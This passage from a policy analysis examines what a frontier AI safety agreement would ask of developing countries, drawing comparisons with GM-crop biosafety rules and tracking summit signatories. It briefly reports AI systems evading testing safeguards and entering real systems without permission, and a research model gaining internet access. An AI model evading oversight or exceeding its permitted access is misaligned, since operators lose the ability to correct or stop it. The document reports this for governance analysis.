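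An equal vote also seems to make developing countries more willing to accept a regime. They argue hard over the ozone fund's budget, but few call the treaty illegitimate. Brazil and the critics of the FATF and the Nuclear Suppliers Group object mainly to rules that bind some countries more than others.

This pattern rests on only five regimes, counting biosafety, and they differ in many ways. The ozone regime, for example, combined a large fund, an equal vote, a trade ban and ready substitutes, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered most. The best evidence comes from governments that changed their minds when the terms changed, but there are only about three, China, India and Indonesia, all very large countries. Two dozen smaller countries joined the Montreal Protocol before it had a fund, which suggests that most governments will sign a risk treaty on poor terms. The Basel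 Convention on hazardous waste and the Minamata Convention on mercury would be good further tests of the pattern, since they also ask poorer countries to control a hazard.

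## What would a frontier AI safety agreement ask of a developing country?

A frontier AI safety agreement would probably require little directly of most developing countries, but it could change what they are able to buy. By December 2026, no treaty dealt specifically with severe harm from frontier AI. Governments and companies had signed declarations, but the more demanding ideas were still proposals. Nearly all of these proposals would put the main duties on the companies that build the strongest models and on the countries where those companies operate.

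### What the agreements are meant to prevent

To train a frontier model, a company uses thousands of specialized chips to adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model gives useful answers. The company can keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, or publish them as an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can run. It can change or switch off its online service, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

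Governments worry about misuse and about loss of control, where a model acts in ways its operators cannot correct or stop. The Paris Call, a declaration that several governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, covers both. On misuse, it singles out cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

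In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders of about twenty countries wrote that AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one case, in which the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. A rule that applied only to products on sale would have missed this case because the model was still in research.

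*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and left out effects on jobs, the environment and global inequality because the proposals do not directly address them. But at the UN in September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, listed political and economic disruption as a risk alongside loss of control and weapons of mass destruction (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Most of the safety proposals would offer little help to a government that worries mainly about losing call-center jobs.

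### Who would have to do what

A country's duties would depend on its role in the industry.

| Role | Examples | What the texts and proposals would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | A small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese | Test models before release, admit outside evaluators, disclose risks, report incidents, be able to shut a model down |
| States that host developers | United States, China, France, Canada | Set and enforce safety standards, license the largest projects, protect whistleblowers |
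| States that host large data centers | Malaysia, Brazil, United Arab Emirates | License operators, keep track of chips, report large training runs |
| States that only use AI | Most developing countries | Share incident reports, clarify who is liable for damage, apply any agreed conditions to imports |

A country can change roles quickly. If a foreign cloud company builds a large data center there, the government may need to know who is training models in it, even though no local company develops AI models.

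### The declarations and the UN proposals

The Call for Control, which Norway and Finland led, asks companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments and regional organizations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. It asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross agreed thresholds of dangerous capability.

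The text is weaker than the demand for binding government oversight that Garekar describes. It calls testing "mandatory" without saying who would enforce it, and UN members are only to "explore" the new institution. A country that endorsed it would take on no specific duty. Neither the United States nor China had signed when the Dutch government published the text (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

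In the more detailed Paris Call, developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate". They also commit to build ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which covers cases like OpenAI's. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their safety tests in a standard format and to create a shared public collection of testing tools.

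Policy makers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. They also recognize that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, but this recognition falls far short of a right to compensation. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The wording supports this criticism because it names no penalty or inspector.

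In a video message to a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that accepting the declaration's principles should be a condition for access to markets, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). As reported, the proposal does not specify who would impose the condition or whether it would apply to companies or to countries.

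The European Union's AI Act already regulates models this way to some extent, imposing extra safety duties on developers of the largest models offered in the EU, wherever the models were trained. A smaller country that copied Macron's condition would have to turn away companies that had not accepted the principles. The original company signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. The condition could therefore have ruled out some of the cheapest options for a ministry or university.

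At the same summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that a government that buys access to a model should be able to cut it off in an emergency, and that this has "to be a condition of the sale". The Paris Call leaves the shutdown mechanism with the developer, while Mottley's proposal would give the customer one too. Her idea suits an online service, which a contract or a network block can stop, but it would not work well for weights that people have already copied onto their own machines.

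UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the summit to call for an AI risk management framework within a year. It would have six elements, according to allAfrica:

- safety measures that all countries agree to use
- similar methods for testing models
- clear standards, with safeguards to match
- minimum rules on transparency
- outside bodies to evaluate and oversee the most advanced models
- help for every country in carrying out the other five

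Guterres also wants countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses so that they can learn from each other, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The sixth element matters most to a country with no testing staff, but it is also the least specific. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline.

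Singapore has suggested a more formal route. Balakrishnan told the UN that members should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, and perhaps a new body to set technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union and the IAEA do in their fields. Such a treaty sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves most detailed rules to later agreements. The Convention on Biological Diversity worked much like this, and its Cartagena Protocol followed eight years later. A government could therefore join an AI convention early and learn only years later what it had to do.

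### Certifying whole countries

The declarations depend on goodwill. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that would use trade instead, with an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. To be certified, a country would need laws that meet minimum standards and the ability to enforce them. The model comes partly from aviation, where the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls short, and partly from the FATF, which runs the grey list for money laundering.

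Certified countries would refuse AI products whose supply chain included an uncertified country. They could also refuse to export chips, models or other AI products to uncertified countries. In the stronger version of the plan, a country would have to write these trade limits into its own law to keep its certificate. The penalty would apply automatically unless governments acted to remove it, whereas most treaties rely on governments being willing to punish a violator.

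As an example of suitable standards, Trager and colleagues suggest three licences:

- **Models:** Developers would need a licence to train and release a model above a set amount of computing. They would describe the training plan, data and hardware in advance, and the regulator would control access to the finished model, including measures against copying its weights.
- **Companies:** A company that trains models with a lot of computing power would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules before.
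- **Data centers:** Operators with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would have to account for the chips, protect them from attack, report customers who train frontier models, and turn away unlicensed ones.

Trager and colleagues expect developing countries to take part at low cost, because the organization could monitor companies for any government that asked. Each government would still punish violators under its own law. The claim is plausible for a country with no AI developers or large data centers, which would have almost nothing to monitor. Such a country would still have to pass the law, restrict its imports, and convince the certifiers that it could enforce both. The import limits could also affect ordinary exporters if they covered goods designed with AI. The proposal would apply them to "relevant AI products" but does not define the term.

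The plan also depends on the biggest markets joining. If the United States and China stayed out, or set up rival systems, certification would require a developing country to choose between suppliers as well as accept safety rules.

### Thresholds, pauses and caps

A treaty also needs a way to decide which models it covers. Most proposals go by the amount of computing used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Developers can estimate this before training, and more computing usually produces a more capable model. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposed treaty thresholds are generally lower than those in national or EU law, and differ by a factor of 10,000.

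The choice would decide whether the rules covered an ordinary university. Suppose a university has 64 advanced chips, each sustaining about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, roughly the rate of Nvidia's widely used H100. Together they perform about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it comes from | Time to reach it with 64 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's treaty proposal | 11 hours |
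| 10²³ | Tolga Bilge's draft treaty | 45 days |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | 15 months |
| 10²⁵ | The campaign group PauseAI's proposal, and the EU's AI Act | 12 years |

At the lowest threshold, a professor could need permission for an overnight experiment, while at the highest, the university could train models for a decade without coming under the treaty. Low thresholds have some justification, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes too lenient. Miotti and Wasil would review theirs at least once a year. But every reduction could bring smaller laboratories under the treaty, and a poor country's university would have to keep up with the changes.

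Capability thresholds, which the Call for Control favours, avoid this problem because they are based on what a model can do. But they depend on immature tests. Scholefield and colleagues cite a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also cite Righetti's point that a model that can't answer hard biology questions is probably no help in making a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous. States could therefore meet because a model had crossed a threshold and still disagree about whether it was a threat.

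Scholefield and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. Above a computing threshold, an international network of AI safety institutes would audit the model, the developer's security and its management, and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Their organization, the Existential Risk Observatory, is devoted to extinction risk, so it is unsurprising that they favour a power to stop projects. The institutes they listed as existing in early 2025 were those of the UK, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Kenya also belonged to the institutes' international network, but rich countries would still have held most of the power to pause development.

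Other proposals would cap development for everyone. Bilge's draft would let only a joint international laboratory build models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and Wasil would reserve training above 10²⁴ FLOP for a multinational consortium.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk also called for a slowdown in September 2026, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta opposed one, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Balakrishnan thinks it is too late for a halt because of the rivalry between the United States and China and the money at stake.

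Under a cap, a country that only uses AI would have to keep large unauthorized training runs out of its territory, which should be easy if it has no large data center. It would also have to wait longer for better models.

### Export controls already apply

Developing countries can decline to sign a declaration, but export controls affect them whether or not they agree. An American rule on AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now requires a US licence because of the risk that they will be diverted. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting. The rule also restored licence requirements for several longer lists of countries, including Egypt and Pakistan.

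The rule also applies to rented computing. An operator needs a licence for chips in a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies based in countries under an American arms embargo. China is the main target, but the embargo list has long included Haiti, Somalia and Sudan. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the aim was to stop buyers from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

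In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export-control rule that would have capped chip sales to most countries and required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before most of it had taken effect.

China has begun to control exports too, and in October 2026 it proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but customers could still use them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

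These controls limit who can build or run powerful systems, mostly for reasons of national security. They are not safety agreements and do not require anyone to test a model. But they cover some of the same materials that a safety treaty would, and governments could tighten them without consulting the countries that import chips.

### One country under three sets of rules

A hypothetical country of 20 million people has no AI developer and no large data center. Its health ministry pays an American company for online access to a frontier model, which nurses in 4,000 clinics use to look up treatment guidelines. Its agricultural university has the 64 chips described above and uses them to run an open-weight model from a Chinese company, which staff have adapted to answer farmers' questions in the main local language.

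**Duties on developers only.** If both companies follow rules like the Paris Call's, parliament doesn't have to pass anything, and the ministry gets a clearer account of the model's known faults. The ministry may also hear sooner about a serious incident, but the warning will help only if someone there receives it and has the authority to act.

The ministry may not learn much from the company's test results about how the service performs in its own clinics. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African and Caribbean languages. Ministry staff could use the shared testing tools to test the service in the local language themselves, but the declaration includes no funding for their time.

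The shutdown promise could also hurt the ministry. If the company found a dangerous fault and stopped the model, 4,000 clinics would lose the service at once, and the Paris Call does not require a replacement or a notice period. The ministry would need its own backup, even if that was only printed guidelines.

The university would see almost no change. Its copy runs on its own machines, so the Chinese developer can't shut it down or repair it. A student could remove the safeguards, and the Paris Call only asks developers to acknowledge that risk.

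**Certification with trade limits.** Suppose the United States and the EU belong to a certification system and China does not. If the country also stays out, the US government could bar the American company from selling to the ministry. The university could also have trouble buying new chips, and a local software company might lose its foreign customers.

If the country joins, the ministry keeps its service. With 64 chips and no large training runs, the university would not need any of the three suggested licences. The government would still have to pass the licensing law and either hire inspectors or ask the international organization to monitor companies for it. An office with a $500,000 annual budget would cost 2.5 cents per person, so finding qualified staff would probably be harder than paying them.

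The agreement would hurt the university more. The government would have to keep out AI from uncertified countries, including the Chinese model the university uses. The university might be able to keep its current version, depending on how the law treated existing copies, but it could not lawfully import the next one. If it switched to a model from a certified country, it would have to repeat the work on the local language.

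The ban would also be hard to enforce, because a student can download the weights from home. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that export controls would have to adapt.

**Limits on chips and weights.** Suppose instead that there is no agreement, but the United States and China tighten their export controls. The ministry would notice little at first, because the model runs in the American company's own data centers and China's draft does not restrict online access. If the ministry wanted to install a Chinese model on its own servers to keep patient records in the country, the supplier might need China's permission.

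The university's current chips would keep working. If it rented extra computing from a Malaysian company, that company would now need an American licence to add advanced chips, which could mean delays or higher prices. If Washington added the university's own country to the list, its next order of chips would need a licence too. The country would have no vote on that decision and could be added without breaking any rule.

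The university could also lose access to better models if developers stopped publishing weights. China's draft exempts weights that are already public, so the university could keep using its current model, but that model would gradually fall behind. The university, like the ministry, could rent a newer model online, but it would then have to pay for each use and send farmers' questions abroad, and the foreign company could withdraw the model at any time.

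## How far does the comparison with biosafety hold, and what does it predict?

The abstract of *Genetically Modified Organisms*, an essay on AI governance, describes how mostly American companies brought genetic modification to market with hopes of longer lives and less poverty, while a few commentators warned of planet-wide catastrophe. The description fits AI almost as well. The two cases are similar enough to support some forecasts of how developing countries would receive a frontier AI agreement, but they differ in ways that change the forecasts.

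### What the two cases share

Both technologies come from very few places. *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) reports that 101 of the 109 most important machine learning models came from the United States, Western Europe or China, and only two came from the Global South, both from Egypt. AI rules come from almost as few places. Of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023, two-thirds originated in the United States, Europe or China, and 7 percent in Latin America and Africa.

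The biggest exporters have also tended to stay outside the agreements. The United States stayed out of the Cartagena Protocol, and both it and China at first stayed out of the Call for Control. The worst harms from both technologies are hard to estimate. Nobody can say with confidence how likely a stray gene is to damage wild maize permanently, or how likely an AI model is to escape its operators' control.

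In both biosafety and AI, most importing countries cannot test the product themselves. Few African governments could assess a GM crop's risks. The international network of AI safety institutes has nine member countries plus the EU's AI Office, and Kenya is the only African member, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026). Orembo argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) that countries without the means to evaluate imported systems depend on evidence from elsewhere, and that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in a new setting. She cites the UN scientific panel's examples of systems that translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A biosafety official who reads a foreign risk assessment faces a similar problem, because the assessment may miss local risks.

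Poorer countries are again choosing between rival models of regulation. *The AI Race* (2025), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, contrasts a largely deregulatory United States with a European Union that regulates by risk. Kenya and Ethiopia have drafted AI bills modeled on Europe's approach, according to Stuff's *AI regulation in Africa* (2026). In that article, two technology law scholars warn that African governments copied data protection and cybercrime laws from Europe in the same way, with little attention to local conditions.

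### What is different about AI

The ecological harm from a GM seed falls mostly near the field where it grows, so a government that refuses the seed avoids most of the risk. Refusing AI protects a country much less, because criminals could use a foreign model to attack its hospitals even if nobody there had ever paid for access. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, expect poorer countries to suffer disproportionately from powerful systems built elsewhere, through lost outsourcing work, deadlier armed conflicts and more durable authoritarian governments. This should make developing countries more willing to support rules on foreign developers than the biosafety record suggests, and less interested in a right to refuse imports. But some AI harms remain local. For example, a medical chatbot that fails in Hausa mainly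 endangers patients whose clinics use it.

Customs officers can inspect seed, although a great deal of it got past them in Brazil, and the Cartagena Protocol lets the importing government stop a shipment. Customs officers cannot inspect an online service, but the government of the developer's country can cut it off, even after foreign customers have come to depend on it. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest Mythos and Fable models, according to *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026). Anthropic then withdrew the models worldwide (iTnews, *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*). Two weeks later, Washington let the company supply some "trusted" American firms, as the South China Morning Post reported in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Governments are therefore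 likely to see AI safety rules partly as a threat to their supply of AI.

Open-weight models create the opposite problem, because an importing country that promised to keep one out would struggle to keep the promise.

GM crops usually needed approval before farmers could plant them legally, so a refusal took nothing away from farmers who had never grown them. AI systems are already in use. Ethiopia and Rwanda, for example, have used them to screen for tuberculosis and cervical cancer. Restrictions on AI could take away tools people already rely on, so they should meet stronger resistance than restrictions on GM seed did. The closest biosafety precedent is southern Brazil, where farmers planted smuggled GM soybeans and the government later gave in.

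India has already tried something like the Protocol's consent rule. In March 2024, its IT ministry told companies to get government approval before launching new AI tools, but withdrew the requirement within weeks after industry objected, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025). India's moratorium on GM eggplant has lasted far longer, but it did not threaten any Indian company's existing eggplant business.

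Under the Protocol, importing governments do much of the work, whereas an AI agreement would put its first duties on American and Chinese companies. That would make joining less burdensome, so more countries should sign without much argument, and the lack of a regulator would do less damage.

It also gives poorer countries less influence, because Washington and Beijing could agree on limits without them. *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, from the South African research institute ISS Africa, argues that rough parity between the two makes a deal more likely, as it did with nuclear weapons. That precedent is less encouraging for other countries, since American and Soviet negotiators largely drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nearly all developing countries negotiated together on biosafety, but Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, expect no united bloc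 on AI. They think India, Brazil and the Gulf states have too little in common with most African and small island states, and predict loose cooperation on specific issues such as data in local languages and the price of computing power.

AI also changes faster than genetically modified crops. Regulators in 2020 were still assessing insect-resistant crops much like those of the 1990s, so a country could wait and learn from its neighbours. ISS Africa puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months, so a regulator who spent the Protocol's full 270 days on a new American model might finish after a Chinese company had matched it. Importing countries will therefore have to rely on other people's tests even more than they did with crops.

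Public opinion can also change suddenly. *Go Mobilize*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that compares protests against GM food and AI, says that a few trigger events quickly turned Europeans against GM food and were crucial to Europe's stricter rules. A serious AI disaster could have a similar effect in any country, and would overturn forecasts based on present attitudes.

The two cases also differ in who wants rules. Exporters of GM crops said their products were safe, and poorer importers insisted on a treaty, whereas some AI developers and several wealthy governments now warn of catastrophe themselves. LaForge contrasts their worry about misuse with developing countries' greater worry about "missed use", meaning benefits that never arrive. Developing countries would probably feel less ownership of an AI safety treaty than of the Cartagena Protocol, so they could receive it more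 as they did the nuclear and money-laundering rules. But Barbados co-hosted the November 2026 summit on AI safety, and small states that expect to suffer from other countries' mistakes may want strict rules as much as anyone does.

### Six predictions

These predictions run roughly from most to least secure. The biosafety record in several countries supports the first three, while the last three depend more on how governments write the agreement.

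1. Many developing countries will sign, and few will carry out duties that need their own staff. A signature costs a foreign ministry little and earns goodwill, while a regulator needs a budget every year. The Cartagena Protocol had this result in much of Africa. Many African countries have also passed data protection laws without setting up or properly funding an oversight body, according to the scholars in Stuff. Cai and Guan observe that getting developing countries onto a list of signatories is the easy part. The prediction applies only if the agreement gives work to importing governments, as a certification system would. It would be wrong if, five years after such an agreement took effect, more than half of its developing-country members had the required law and had published at least one decision or test of their own.

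2. Governments will object much more to losing access than to safety testing. Tests before release take place abroad at the developer's expense, whereas a trade limit or a cap on training could remove a tool from a ministry or delay a better one. Pakistan put the worry concisely at the UN in September 2026, when its foreign minister said that pacing AI "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". This should hold as long as testing does not itself delay access for long and no equally good substitute is available. A few governments oppose almost any rule made in advance, as Argentina's does, so a single objector would prove little. Widespread opposition to testing that caused no delay would refute the prediction. So would broad acceptance, without compensation, of a market-access condition that excluded a popular model.

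3. Some of the hardest fights will take place inside countries. Paarlberg's comparison of Brazil, China, India and Kenya found that only China had officially approved commercial planting of GM crops by 2001, and that the other three were holding back, in some cases over their own farmers' objections, according to Paarlberg. Later conflicts in Kenya, Uganda and the Philippines set ministers, judges, presidents and farmers against one another. AI would divide health ministries and software companies that want the newest tools from unions, privacy regulators and campaigners who want limits. The mechanism needs a domestic decision that people can challenge, such as a new law or a ban on a product. An agreement that bound only foreign companies would give them little to fight over. If a dozen developing countries passed laws under an AI agreement and none of the laws met a lawsuit, a veto or a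 long delay in parliament, the comparison with biosafety would have failed on this point.

4. Where rules restrict access, people will use open-weight models anyway. Indian farmers grew unapproved Bt cotton because it worked and they could get the seed, and a model is easier to copy than seed is to smuggle. The user still needs a computer and electricity. Only about half of the people in Sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022, and countries there average 87 blackouts a year, according to Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries*. Informal use would therefore start in universities and city businesses, though smaller models that run on phones could spread it further. The prediction also requires that a good enough model is already public. If developers stopped publishing weights, the supply would gradually become outdated. Surveys before and after a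 ban could test this. If most developers who had used the banned model reported a year later that they had stopped, and had not moved to another unapproved one, the prediction would be wrong.

5. Money and an equal vote will raise acceptance, but mainly countries that others need will obtain them, as India and China did over ozone. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) suggests that the strongest argument for including poorer countries in AI governance is that a regime must be global to work, partly because bad actors can move. That gives some leverage to countries that host large data centers, such as Malaysia and Brazil, and much less to a country with only a few dozen chips. If hosts of large data centers joined quickly with no funding and no vote, the terms would matter less than the ozone case suggests. A generous fund with an equal vote that still failed to attract them would be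 even stronger evidence against the prediction.

6. The laws of small countries will tend to follow their largest export market, while their purchases follow price and convenience. European buyers influenced Egypt's decision on GM potatoes, and European law now influences African AI bills. But developers choose models for practical reasons. In Uganda, the makers of Sunflower, a language model for several languages, built it on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3, then used Google's Gemma for newer work because it needed less computing and could run on phones, according to Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*. Copied laws and mixed purchases can coexist until a trade rule forces a choice of supplier. Mexico, China and South Africa did not simply follow either side on GM crops, so large countries would probably resist such a choice. The prediction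 would be wrong for small ones if several joined a certification system that excluded their main AI supplier and actually replaced its products within two or three years.

### Was caution a mistake or a defence?

People who broadly accept these facts about GM crops still draw opposite lessons for AI. *Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations*, by Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth, calls the Cartagena Protocol one of the biggest barriers to innovation in biotechnology, especially for countries short of food. It argues that precautionary rules spread even though scientists now agree that GM crops are safe. Tech Policy Press' *Why Hasty AI Regulation Could Hurt Africa* makes a similar case about AI, arguing that most African countries have almost none of the institutions needed to enforce AI rules, and that early regulation would stifle a young industry and distract from its more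 pressing problems.

Delay did harm, as the estimates for Nigeria's cowpea suggest. But India and Bangladesh were both parties to the Protocol and made opposite decisions about the same eggplant, so Ludlow and colleagues probably blame the Protocol for too much. Their argument also applies poorly to frontier AI because it depends on a scientific consensus that the product is safe. No such consensus exists for the strongest models, partly because of incidents like the one that led OpenAI to pause its training.

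Others regard precaution as the only protection poor countries had. In *Seeds of Resistance* (2025), Navdanya, an Indian organization that campaigns for traditional seeds, calls the promotion of GM crops in Africa a new form of food colonialism. A more moderate argument is that countries without laboratories, or the money to repair damage, needed a legal right to say no. African negotiators asked for that right themselves, and it still has uses. Tsioumani (2021), in *Biosafety*, points out that the Protocol gives governments a forum in which to follow new products such as GM fish and insects. *A precautionary approach to artificial intelligence*, in Gulf Times, similarly proposes that governments act on AI before scientists are certain about the risks.

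Governments often refused crops without assessing them, as Kenya's cabinet did when it banned GM food, and this weakens this defence. Such decisions hurt farmers who wanted the crops, and nobody compensated them. India's caution about GM eggplant is easier to defend because India is a center of eggplant diversity.

For AI, much depends on whether refusing a system would keep its harm out, as it could with a diagnostic tool that nobody has tested on local patients. The scholars in Stuff want governments to consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive areas such as health care until African countries have better rules. A broad moratorium could also stop the cancer and tuberculosis screening in Ethiopia and Rwanda. Before imposing one, a health ministry would need to compare the cases that screening catches with the patients it misdiagnoses, much as economists weighed the Nigerian cowpea's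 benefits against its possible harm.

Refusal would do almost nothing against a cyberattack or an engineered disease that began abroad, so protection from those has to come from rules on developers elsewhere. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, recommends in *Risky Business* that developing countries press the Global North for strong regulation of AI that could be misused in biology, while making sure that the rules do not block its use in health care and pandemic preparedness. A government could do this without AI inspectors of its own.

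## How have developing countries responded to frontier AI safety so far?

Most developing countries have signed no text that deals specifically with severe harm from frontier AI, and until recently few had been present when such texts were written. Those that spoke about the subject at the UN in 2026 mostly accepted that somebody should oversee the strongest models, but they also wanted access to the technology and a say in the rules. In India and Brazil, whose budgets break down AI spending, the money has gone mainly toward building and using AI.

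### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to its declaration along with the EU, according to IAPP's *AI safety agreement draws global support*. The 28 included ten low- or middle-income countries that attended at Britain's invitation: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine.

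The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a leaders' declaration that only rich countries signed and a ministerial statement on severe risks signed by 27 countries and the EU. Mexico signed the ministerial statement, but China and Brazil, which had both backed the Bletchley Declaration, did not.

By the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, the focus had moved from safety to "open," "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the summit's statement, but the United States and Britain did not (The Brussels Times, *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*, 2025). The British government complained that the statement did too little on national security.

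The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in a developing country. Eighty-eight countries and international organizations endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. The declaration is voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

Support grew from 28 countries to more than 80 as the texts moved away from severe risk. The hosts also invited more governments each time, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth reflects developing countries' reluctance to sign safety agreements.

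The same problem affects the UN's best-known figure on exclusion. In 2024 its advisory body on AI reviewed seven major international initiatives, including the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Only the seven members of the G7 belonged to all of them, and at least a hundred countries belonged to none, according to *Architecture Without an Architect*. Most of the seven were clubs or invitation-only meetings, so the figure shows which countries were included but is little evidence of which would have refused. The New Delhi summit has since made the figure out of date.

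The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, was open to every member. Guterres said that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined any discussion on AI, allAfrica reported. He probably meant meetings devoted to AI, since every member has a seat in the General Assembly, which adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. Even so, over half of the UN's members were new to a debate that had been running for years.

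Votes in the UN General Assembly are a better measure of opinion than summit guest lists. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. However, about 70 countries did not vote, and voting yes committed a country to nothing, because the panel's reports are not binding.

### The two calls of autumn 2026

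The Call for Control, published on 21 September 2026, asks for testing before release and a possible international institution. Its launch list, published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland, has 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye are the only low- or middle-income countries on the list. Nobody signed from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later.

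Of the ten low- and middle-income countries that had backed the Bletchley Declaration, only Kenya and Türkiye were on the new list. Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Ukraine were missing. Rich countries were more likely to sign again, but only eight of 18 did. France, Britain, Japan and the United States were among those that did not.

A missing name does not prove that a country refused to sign, because it isn't clear whom the two Nordic governments that organized the Call approached. But further leaders could add their names, and the text was unusually easy to accept because it created no duty for a country that only uses AI. A government that cared about the subject and had no other objection could have signed with little effort.

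The Paris Call began with even less support. Its first list, on 9 November, had six governments, and only Bahrain was outside Europe and North America (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day, when Government.nl published the text. Two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government. He named none of them in the remarks that allAfrica reported, so the share of developing countries among the nine newcomers is unknown.

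| Text | Countries | African signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 58 | Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa |
| Call for Control at launch, September 2026 | 20 | Kenya, South Africa |
| Paris Call on 10 November 2026 | 9 | Sierra Leone |

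Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, is an unexpected early signatory. Its president, Julius Maada Bio, paired his support with a call for closer cooperation on frontier AI security and a greater African voice in global governance, according to the Office of the President's *Sierra Leone’s President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Stronger Global Cooperation*.

Kenya appears on four of the five lists, more than any other African country. France also brought it into this year's G7 talks as a partner country, along with India and Brazil, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A handful of governments get most of the invitations, and Kenyan diplomats have had three years of practice that their counterparts in Malawi or Laos have not.

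### What governments said at the UN

About two-thirds of the statements in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026 mentioned AI (128 of 194), up from five statements in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A later UN News report, carried by Global Issues as *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), put the figure at 135 leaders.

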